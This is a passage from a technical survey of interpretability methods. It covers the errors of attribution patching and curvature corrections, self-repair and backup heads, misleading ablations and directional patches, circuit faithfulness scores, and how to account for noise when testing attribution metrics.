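The error comes from changes in the rate along the way. At the start, the rate itself changes at speed δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. If that speed stayed constant, the rate would end δᵀHδ away from where it began, and its average would be half that far away. The full expression is therefore

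Δ = ∇M(a)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder.

The remainder comes from changes in curvature along the path. If H changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L·‖δ‖³/6. Doubling the step doubles the estimate, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight, so gradient estimates work best for small steps.

If M(a) = a², moving a from 1 to 0 changes M by -1. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate of the change is -2, twice the true value. Adding the curvature term of +1 gives exactly -1 because the remainder is 0.

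### Starting on a flat part

The opposite failure occurs when the path starts on a flat part of the function and leaves it later. Attribution patching then underestimates a connection that matters, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes as a known weakness of the method.

Attention easily produces flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. A head turns its scores into weights that add up to 1, so when one score is far above the others, small changes to it barely affect the weights. Take two positions with scores of 10 and 0. The first has a weight of 0.99995, and the gradient of that weight with respect to its score is about 0.000045. If a patch lowers the score by 20, the gradient estimate of the fall in the weight is 0.0009, but the actual fall is 0.9999. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many queries and keys in trained models whose large effects were underestimated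 for this reason. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after the patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

This repair deals only with the nonlinearity next to the patched activation. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises as the change passes through later layers. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole path to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large in three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). A correction based on a neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

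### A reliability score and a correction

Because the curvature term is computable without making the intervention, it can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score of an estimate as

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|∇M(a)·δ|),

the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate. High values mean low reliability, despite the name. For M(a) = a², moving from 1 to 0 gives R = 2/(2·2) = 0.5, and the error is indeed half the size of the estimate. When the remainder is small, R approximates the relative error. An R near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

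Adding the curvature term to the estimate gives the corrected version,

p_corrected = ∇M(a)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ.

The program can compute the required term without writing out H, which would have 589,824 entries for an activation of 768 numbers. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result to get the vector Hδ. It then takes the dot product of Hδ with δ. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching.

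The correction can overshoot when the step is long. For M(a) = a⁵, moving from 1 to 0 again changes M by -1. The gradient estimate is -5 and the curvature term is +10, so the corrected estimate is +5, which has the wrong sign and is further from the actual change than the gradient estimate.

The multi-step version divides the path into K equal pieces:

1. Set s = δ/K and start at the current activation.
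2. Compute the gradient and curvature at the current point, and record ∇M·s + ½·sᵀHs.
3. Move the activation by s and repeat until it reaches its replacement.
4. Add up the K recorded numbers.

With five steps, the estimate for a⁵ is -0.85, close to the true change of -1. Each of K steps is 1/K as long as the full change, so the upper bound on its remainder is 1/K³ as large. Adding the K bounds gives a total 1/K² as large, or 1/25 for five steps.

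This guarantee assumes that the curvature changes smoothly. Zhang and Wang estimated L at three points on each path and checked the resulting error limit for a single step. The error stayed within the limit in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B. A true limit would hold in every case, but three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest, so in practice the formula gives an approximate limit.

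### The three-unit network where the output has levelled off

At (1.5, 0.2, 1), removing unit 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.2, but the output doesn't start to fall until h1 drops below 0.8.

| Method | Predicted drop in y |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 0 |
| Gradient plus curvature term | 0 |
| Five steps | 0.6 |
| Ten steps | 0.75 |
| Gradient at the midpoint, h1 = 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Integral along the path | 0.8 |
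| Actual drop | 0.8 |

The curvature correction can't help here because the function is flat around the starting point, so both derivatives are zero there. The five-step version takes the gradient at h1 = 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The gradient is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the last two, so the total is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. More steps bring the estimate closer to the actual change, but the factor of K² doesn't apply because ReLU has a corner, and the error can be as large as one step.

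The reliability score is 0/0 in this case. Zhang and Wang treat a zero estimate as infinitely unreliable, so their procedure flags unit 1. It also flags unit 3, which is disconnected and has no effect. Only making the intervention or following the whole path can therefore show whether a flagged unit with a zero estimate has an effect.

Reducing h1 by different amounts shows the same problem without calculus. Reducing it by 10% has no effect, as the gradient of 0 predicts, but halving it lowers the output by 0.05 and removing it lowers the output by 0.8.

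The midpoint estimate does badly in this network, where it turns an underestimate of 0.8 into an overestimate of 0.7. It relies on a single gradient, though it is still useful in other cases and is exact for any function with constant curvature. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) patched a model's whole state at once and found that gradients taken halfway along a path were closer to the true effect than those taken at the start.

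### Moving one component or all of them

The integral in the table moves unit 1 alone and keeps unit 2 at 0.2. A more common version of integrated gradients, which takes less computation, moves every component at once and computes all the scores from the same few points, as in the circuit-discovery method of the previous section. If both units shrink to zero together, the output starts to fall when they have lost about 41% of their values, and the integral assigns 0.88 to unit 1 and 0.12 to unit 2. These scores add up to 1, the effect of removing both units, but removing unit 1 alone has an effect of 0.8 and removing unit 2 alone has none. Because this version divides the joint effect between the units, a test that alters components one at a time will count the difference between the scores and the individual effects as an error.

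Following a separate path for each component is accurate but slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that, with ten points per path, testing the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt and take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

Their own correction is much faster because it processes all the heads together, but this causes a similar problem. If δ contains the steps of all the heads, each head's share of Hδ includes its interactions with the others. Take M = a·b with both activations at 1. Zeroing a changes M by -1, which the gradient predicts exactly. The curvature product for both steps together adds 0.5 to the estimate for a, making it -0.5 instead of -1. The single-component formula needs the curvature for that component alone, so anyone who uses a batched version should check it against direct patching on a sample.

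### Results from trained networks

Early evidence suggested that attribution patching estimated effect sizes poorly. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and actual effects for every connection and found an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. They concluded that the estimates were about twice too large. This was true of the outliers they examined, because the output rose quickly at first and then levelled off along the path from the original activation to the patched one. The slope alone doesn't show that the other estimates were too large. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 1.02. The estimates therefore varied about as much as the actual effects, and the low slope came mainly from scatter.

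Even so, the same estimates recovered published circuits better overall than ACDC, which makes real interventions. Finding the right connections evidently requires less accuracy than measuring their effects, although *InterpBench* showed that hand-made circuits are an unreliable standard.

Zhang and Wang ran the broadest recent test, covering 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the top-5 relative error for five of them. The names task is indirect object identification, and the facts task is completing a factual sentence.

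| Model and task | Gradient | One curvature step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |

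The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots, as in the a⁵ example, and more than doubles the error. Using five steps fixes this.

In the rows for facts, integrated gradients along a separate path leaves an error of 40% on Gemma, although it should equal activation patching exactly, apart from the error of using a limited number of points. Adding points may not reduce this error much, since on Pythia's names task the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. If more points don't remove the error, it has another cause, such as a difference in how the two programs define the intervention. The published figures aren't enough to identify that cause. A tester who sees this pattern should look for a mismatch between the prediction and the measurement before concluding that the metric is at fault.

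Such errors can move a head far from its true place in a ranking. L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2) detects repeated words in the names task. Its actual effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but the gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. The curvature correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was easily high enough to flag the estimate as unreliable, although the actual error was 3.4 times the size of the estimate. The correction barely changed Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which was 0.568 for the whole ranking before it and 0.567 after. An overall rank correlation can therefore miss a change that determines whether a head belongs to the circuit, so the overlap among the top components is worth reporting too.

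The reliability score is a helpful but rough general warning. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all the components tested, and only 36% of the flags were correct. The score was much more accurate once Zhang and Wang set aside the quarter of components with the smallest steps or effects. Even so, on GPT-2's names task, correcting only the heads flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation.

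The accuracy of the estimate depends as much on where a researcher patches as on the method. In Pythia-410M, the median error of the plain gradient estimate was 35.2% for neurons patched before their nonlinearity and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. For individual SAE features in GPT-2, estimated and actual effects had a correlation of at least 0.9996. Each feature is a small part of the residual stream, so removing one changes the stream only slightly. Attribution patching can therefore be very accurate for small components even when it is inaccurate for the vectors that contain them.

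The estimates can also be accurate in one model and wrong in a similar one, so they should be tested in each model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the layers that generate the robot's movements. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significant. Swapped directions caused the worst errors. In several layers of π0.5, the estimates were slightly positive (0.0002 to 0.0013), while the actual effects were strongly negative (-0.05 to -0.35). Leaving out the swapped directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251.

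### Networks close to perfect performance

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five small transformers to keep track of nested brackets until they made almost no mistakes, then predicted how much the loss would change if each component were set to its average value. Three of the five correlations between predicted and measured changes were negative (-0.218, -0.194 and -0.632), and the other two were 0.110 and 0.585.

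The figures show that the estimates were useless, but they don't establish that the estimates point the wrong way, because with ten components per network only the -0.632 comes close to being distinguishable from chance. McCann attributes the result to gradients becoming small and noisy near the end of training, while the loss curves upwards in every direction. The choice of output measure probably contributes, since a loss close to zero can hardly fall any further, which is the same problem as with KL divergence. A logit difference has no such floor and might have given better estimates.

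On Pythia-70m, a much larger network trained on ordinary text, the correlation between predicted and actual output change was 0.05 for the gradient estimate and 0.98 for integrated gradients. These figures come from only six blocks and eight short passages. On the bracket networks, the correlation for integrated gradients was above 0.9995.

McCann warns against reading much into that last number. Integrating the gradient along the path from the current activation to its average gives the effect of mean ablation by definition, so the comparison checks only whether the program samples enough points to approximate the integral, and provides no evidence about a mechanism. McCann's harder test used one network's scores to predict the effects of ablations in another network, trained separately and rotated into matching coordinates. This prediction could have failed, and it succeeded only in part,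 with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

If a sample of interventions reveals how wrong the estimates are, it can also help to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call their version of this idea Guided-AP. For a single prompt it has four steps:

1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
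2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates into eight equal groups, draw a few from each group at random, and measure their effects exactly.
3. Take the median of the errors in this sample and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

Suppose the sampled errors, actual minus estimated, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. The median is 0.03, so we add 0.03 to the estimate for every unmeasured component. The outlier of 0.50 raises the mean to 0.124, which would be far too large a correction for a typical component.

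With 256 measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each, Guided-AP lowered the average error on three tasks by 17 to 26%. The comparison was with a strong baseline that used the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. Guided-AP computes its shift from a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues computed it from the components with the largest estimates instead, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks. The errors of high-scoring components are not typical of the rest, so the prediction test should also draw its components at random.

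To estimate average effects over many prompts, the method learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts of the same task. This lowered the error by 75 to 79% for factual completion in two models, without exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the earlier measurements directly as estimates of the average effects was 6 to 15 times worse, so the gradient estimates contributed information. But the same procedure raised the error by 52% for the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. On each earlier prompt, the method measured only the components with the largest estimates, and their errors there may not have represented their errors in general. A learned correction therefore needs its own prediction test on prompts not used to fit it.

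## When the intervention itself misleads

A prediction test treats the measured change in output as the correct answer. The change is real, but it may not be the quantity the metric estimates. For example, a metric might estimate what a component contributes when the network runs normally, while the measured change also includes how other components react to its removal. When the two disagree, researchers should check the intervention before they reject the metric.

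### Components that can replace each other

In the three-unit network, the input (1.2, 1.1, 1) makes h1 + h2 equal 2.3, well above the level at which the output stops rising.

| Units set to zero | h1 + h2 | Output y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1 | |
| Unit 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither unit 1 nor unit 2 matters, and would penalize a metric that scored them above the disconnected unit 3. Subtracting the sum of the single drops from the joint drop reveals the problem. The result is 0 if the effects are additive, and here it is 1 - (0 + 0) = 1. It can also be negative. If the output were h1·h2 with both units at 1, removing either or both would lower it by 1, giving 1 - (1 + 1) = -1.

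### Later layers that compensate

Unit 2 has the same value whether or not unit 1 is present. In a language model, later components can also change their output when an earlier one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this response in a seven-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely word with its total effect, the change in that logit after ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output.

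To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time and recomputed every later layer's direct effect. In their examples, a later attention layer began to contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the most likely word, but lowered it less once the layer that raised it was ablated. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units, so dropout can't be why the model tolerates missing layers.

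The two responses can produce the same measured drop. Suppose that component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component N subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net of 0.3. Removing P also stops N's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. Suppose instead that N contributes nothing until P is removed, and then adds 0.7. The logit again falls by 0.3. N's contribution in the unaltered run distinguishes the two cases, since it is -0.7 in the first and 0 in the second. In the first case, no component has replaced P's contribution, and the small drop correctly measures the combined contribution of P and N.

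*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair is often of the first kind. In GPT-2's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, all seven heads that fitted its "dose law" already opposed the ablated heads in the unaltered model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about -0.2, and this pattern developed during training. When the researchers changed the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Removing a layer should therefore remove some of the correction too.

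Real backups also exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one after another. As it removed more of them, the backup heads responded more strongly, while the heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped suppressing them.

### Measuring compensation for a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to individual heads and ordinary text. They define

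self-repair = Δlogit - ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair occurred in many later heads across several models, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the correct word's logit. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change measured after removal. An average over many tokens can hide this variation, so researchers should also report the spread.

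Part of the effect needs no response from any head or MLP. The model divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its length before computing logits. Let S be this factor before the ablation and S' the factor afterwards. Rushing and Nanda show that, when nothing else responds,

Δlogit = (S/S' - 1)·logit + (S/S')·ΔDE.

Suppose that the correct word's logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the residual stream so that S/S' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02·15 - 1.02·0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, resample ablation raised S/S' above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation did so on all of them. Across models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda consider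 this figure only a rough indication.

If the metric is meant to measure what a head adds directly, researchers should hold the later components and the scaling factor at their original values. If it is meant to measure what the network would lose without the head, the measurement should include how later components respond. When those components only partly compensate for the missing head, the most important heads still stand out, because a few heads have much larger effects than the rest. Heads near a cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified.

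### Removing components together

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If researchers already know the main components, they can remove those first and then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining component. At (1.2, 1.1, 1), removing unit 2 doesn't change y while unit 1 is present but lowers y by 1 once unit 1 is gone, so the effect of removing unit 2 grows by 1. Removing unit 3 has no effect in either case.

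*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this approach on GPT-2 small, using the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. Earlier work had identified eight backups among the other 141 heads. Ranking the 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. A low score under single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part in a task.

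When nobody knows which components to remove first, random subsets can help:

1. Draw a random subset of the other components, remove it and record the output.
2. Remove the component of interest as well and record the further drop.
3. Repeat with many subsets and average the further drops.

In the three-unit network, four subsets are possible for unit 1: none of the others, unit 2, unit 3, or both. The further drops are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Unit 2 also gets 0.5, and unit 3 gets 0. The average depends on how large the subsets are, so researchers have to report their sizes.

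*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tested whether particular heads enable a model to recover from corrupted input. At each layer, it drew three random subsets each of four, six and eight heads from the layer's eight, and made the selected heads attend equally to all earlier positions. Three draws per size are few for estimating any one head's contribution, and the three subsets of eight are identical because each contains every head. The selected heads also still passed on information, so the intervention tests the effect of where they attend, and fully ablating them might give a different result.

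### Activations that no input produces

Removing many components at once also makes the network more likely to enter a state that never occurs on a real input. Later layers' responses to that state may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

Consider a network with two hidden units whose activations always add up to 1, and with the output

y = h1 - 4·ReLU(0.5 - h1 - h2).

On real inputs the argument of the ReLU is always -0.5, so the second term is zero and y equals h1. A researcher replaces h2 on an input where the activations are (0.2, 0.8) and the output is 0.2.

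| Replacement for h2 | h1 + h2 | Output y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.2 | -1.0 | 1.2 |
| Value on another input, 0.1 | 0.3 | -0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average value, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

Zeroing unit 2 activates a term that is inactive on every real input. Resampling h2 to 0.1 does the same, because 0.1 is a normal value for h2 but never occurs when h1 is 0.2. Checking each activation separately would miss this. Replacing h2 with its average leaves the term inactive only because the threshold is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the average would activate the term too.

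*Whose Effect Is It?* recounts how Grant and colleagues separate harmless divergences from normal activations, which lie in directions that don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. A large divergence is therefore a reason to suspect a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. A small one can still mislead, because patching a single direction can activate a hidden pathway even though it moves the activation no further than the difference between the two runs.

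A more direct sign is an effect that changes greatly between reasonable replacements, as in the table. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the length of the residual stream most, or holding the normalisation factor fixed. They also suggest path patching, but this measures a different effect because it alters a component's contribution along selected routes only. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, the backup heads that responded to a full ablation showed almost no increase when researchers removed the ablated heads' contributions only from the inputs of selected later heads.

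Another remedy is to retrain the network, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 for scores that rank the pixels of an image. They removed the highest-ranked pixels, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with these gaps, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held useful information.

When researchers remove an input and retrain, the result describes the new network rather than the original. Suppose that two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal and the original network uses only x1. If researchers remove x1 and retrain, the new network can use x2 and lose no accuracy. They could then conclude that x1 is unimportant, although the original network depended on it completely. Retraining measures whether other inputs can supply the same information, so it suits claims about the data better than claims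 about one trained network.

### Patching a direction through an inactive pathway

Patching one direction of an activation vector can also produce the right output by the wrong route. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network whose three hidden units are

h = (x, 0, x), with output y = 2·h2 + h3.

Unit 1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Unit 3 carries x to the output.

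Let x be 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, so the activations differ by Δ = (1, 0, 1). Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds (d·Δ)·d to the base activation. For d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, this adds (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 2·0.5 = 1. This matches the source output, although unit 3 stays at 0. The difference in unit 1 determines how far the patch moves the activation along d, which also changes unit 2.

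The problem shows up in two ways. Unit 2 has a value of 0.5, which it never takes on real inputs. The effect also disappears when the researcher removes the disconnected part of d, meaning the part that can't affect the output. This leaves (0, 1, 0), and patching along that direction does nothing because the runs don't differ there. The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 passes the same test. Patching along it gives an output of 1, and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0, 1), which also gives 1. For the hidden layer of an MLP, the disconnected part consists of the directions that the output matrix maps to zero.

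Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2's names task. Patching one direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's entire activation raised it by 8%. The entire activation includes that direction, so if the MLP normally used it to carry information about the names, patching the entire activation should also have lowered the logit difference.

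Wu and colleagues dispute that these effects come from dormant pathways, but they would regard confirmed cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". In the three-unit example, the connection from unit 2 is part of the network, and someone could use it to control the output. But a metric is wrong if it identifies d as the place where the network carries x on ordinary inputs. Their argument therefore supports claims about what an intervention can make a network do better than it supports claims about what the network normally does.

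### Training an intervention to have a large effect

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that the DAS training objective can inflate the result. The study compares each learned effect with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning. The learned effect can be larger, even though DAS patches only part of the activation.

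Suppose the activations in the two runs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction that bisects the angle between Δ and (1, 1) adds about (0.854, 0.354), which raises the output by 1.207. The rest of Δ is (0.146, -0.354), which would lower the output by 0.207. Patching the direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation only because it leaves out this part.

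In this linear setting, let θ be the angle between Δ and the direction in which the output increases fastest. The largest effect of any one direction, as a multiple of the effect of the whole, is

½·(1 + 1/cos θ).

At an angle of 45 degrees, the effect can be up to 1.21 times as large as that of the whole. In the study's tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the last activation before the output was 79.7 degrees, which allows an effect about 3.3 times as large.

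DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target word's probability rises. At that last activation, DAS trained this way exceeded the effect of the whole activation in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction clearly could. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When the same search was trained to match the whole activation's effect instead, the result was typically within about 3% of it. Only the loss had changed, so it caused most of the excess.

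In earlier layers, a learned direction often gets its extra effect by changing attention. In one film review, copying the whole activation at a verb produced 9% of the full change in output, but copying only the component along the direction learned by DAS produced 86%. With later attention weights held at their original values, the effect of the learned direction fell to 9%. The learned direction had made the final position attend more to the verb.

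*Whose Effect Is It?* recommends comparing a learned intervention with copying the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, because some information matters only in combination. Researchers should then report the ratio of the learned intervention's effect to the larger of the two copying effects. They should also repeat the learned intervention with attention held fixed. If copying the whole activation has no clear effect, an effect from the learned intervention isn't evidence that the network uses that place.

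This check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't validate the direction. The misleading direction in the linear example would pass, because it had exactly the same effect as the whole activation. Conversely, Makelov and colleagues judged one direction in the residual stream to be highly faithful to the model's computation, although it changed the logit difference by more than the whole vector did (140.7% versus 123.6%). The test for disconnected parts is therefore still necessary.

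### Circuit scores that depend on the procedure

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full network's output that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that this score changes with the ablation method and can exceed 100%.

In the three-unit network, the input (0.25, 0.5, 2) gives a full output of 0.75. For a circuit that contains only unit 1, setting the other units to zero gives an output of 0.25 and a faithfulness of 33%. If unit 2 takes an average value of 0.4 instead, the output is 0.65 and faithfulness is 87%. With an average of 0.7, the output is 0.95 and faithfulness is 127%. The circuit is the same each time, but in the last two cases much of the score comes from the replacement value.

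Faithfulness also depends on whether a circuit is defined by its components or by the connections between them. Suppose component A adds 1 to the output through component B and subtracts 0.3 directly, so the full output is 0.7. A circuit that lists A and B as components keeps both routes and has a faithfulness of 100%. A circuit that lists only the connections from A to B and from B to the output excludes the direct route, so its output is 1 and its faithfulness is 143%. A score above 100% can therefore mean the circuit leaves out something that normally opposes the behaviour.

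Comparing circuits involves further choices. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They asked whether an ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero used the same attention heads. The average intersection over union of the two networks' top ten heads was 0.666, or about eight shared heads.

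But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the network. Because it used the same order for both networks, it tended to select the same heads in each. Breaking ties at random lowered the overlap to 0.028, or about half a shared head, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. A separate scoring method that produced no ties at the cut-off gave an overlap of 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance.

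The same fault can make a useless metric look perfect. At (1.2, 1.1, 1), the gradient score G is 0 for all three units. A program that breaks ties by order would return units 1 and 2 as the top two, which happens to be correct. Swapping the labels of units 1 and 3 would change which units it picks.

Sheng and Fu also ranked three training conditions by the size of their circuits. The ranking was the same whether they treated each head's query and key parts as one component or two, but it changed when they lowered the limit on a circuit's extra loss from 0.08 to 0.04. They recommend that studies state the type of circuit, the extraction rule and threshold, the treatment of ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits. A claim is stronger if the researcher has also tried the other reasonable choices.

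### Outputs that cannot show a change

An output measure at or near its maximum, such as accuracy close to 100%, can hide the effect of an intervention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, DAS had a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation in 1,103 cases at the last activation. In 317 of these, both interventions produced the right answer for every test pair, so accuracy could not show the difference.

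The same limit applies to evidence that an intervention is specific. Sheng and Fu removed components that belonged to the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not to the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse network, accuracy on five multi-rule tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The components mattered more for multi-rule proofs, but the network could have become less confident on the single-rule tasks even though its accuracy stayed near 100%.

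A ceiling in the measure needs a different fix from one inside the network. If accuracy stays at 100% while a logit difference falls, accuracy hid the change, and a continuous measure solves the problem. In the three-unit network at (1.2, 1.1, 1), removing one unit doesn't change y, so recording y more precisely won't help. The researcher can add inputs such as (0.3, 0.4, 1), where each unit has a visible effect, or remove both units together. Measuring h1 + h2 would also show a change for each unit, but the network computes this sum before y, so the claim would have to be about the sum, not y.

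### What an intervention result supports

If altering a component changes the output, the component is relevant under that intervention, for those inputs and that output measure. Lin and Liu list three assumptions that a broader causal conclusion from activation patching requires. The components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant pathways, and the output measure must reflect the property in the claim. Backup heads violate the first assumption, the direction through the dormant unit violates the second, and accuracy at its ceiling can violate the third.

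A positive result doesn't establish that an explanation is unique or complete. Several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour, another component might produce the same change, and components that had no effect when removed alone may matter in combination. A result of zero supports even less. At (1.2, 1.1, 1), removing unit 1 alone leaves y at 1, but it doesn't follow that unit 1 is unimportant. A metric that ranks units 1 and 2 above unit 3 on this input is wrong about single removals and right about joint ones, so whether the ranking counts against the metric depends on which kind of removal the written claim covers.

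## Setting pass marks and allowing for noise

The tests above produce numbers, such as a rank correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual effects. To decide whether a metric passes, researchers need to know how much its score would vary if they repeated the test, and how high the score must be for their intended use.

### What to repeat

| Source of variation | How to repeat the test | Claims that need the repeat |
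|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Draw new inputs, or resample the old ones | Any claim about more than the exact inputs tested |
| Random seed of the metric | Rerun the metric on the same network | Any claim from a metric that samples or fits something |
| Seed of the network's training | Train new networks | Claims about an architecture or training method |
| Prompt wording | Paraphrase the prompts | Claims about a task rather than one template |
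| Settings | Vary thresholds, replacement values and averaging rules | Claims that the result doesn't depend on these choices |

A claim about one published network doesn't require training another. A claim that one SAE design beats another requires several SAEs of each design, and rerunning the metric on the same SAE can't replace them. If a researcher trains m SAEs and runs the metric r times on each, the variance of the average score is

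σ_train²/m + σ_metric²/(m·r),

where σ_train is the standard deviation between SAEs and σ_metric the standard deviation between reruns. Suppose these are 0.03 and 0.02. After 100 runs on a single SAE, the average still has a standard deviation of 0.030, while one run on each of five SAEs brings it down to 0.016.

Whether to add training seeds, evaluations or test maps depends on the measure and the claim. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning agents with and without memory. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between them in how often training succeeds requires 93 training seeds with one evaluation each. Re-evaluating each run three times cuts the number to 46, because most of the variation in this yes-or-no verdict comes from the evaluation. Final success rates really differ between seeds, so estimating them better requires more seeds rather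 than more evaluations. Claims about new environments need more test maps, however many seeds there are.

Reporting only the best seed can be legitimate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does this for SAEs on synthetic data because its proofs are constructive, so one good solution is enough to illustrate them. Across ten SAEs per configuration, the seed substantially changed how well they learned concepts, although the overall trends held. A claim about typical performance needs the mean and the spread, because the best of ten normally distributed scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

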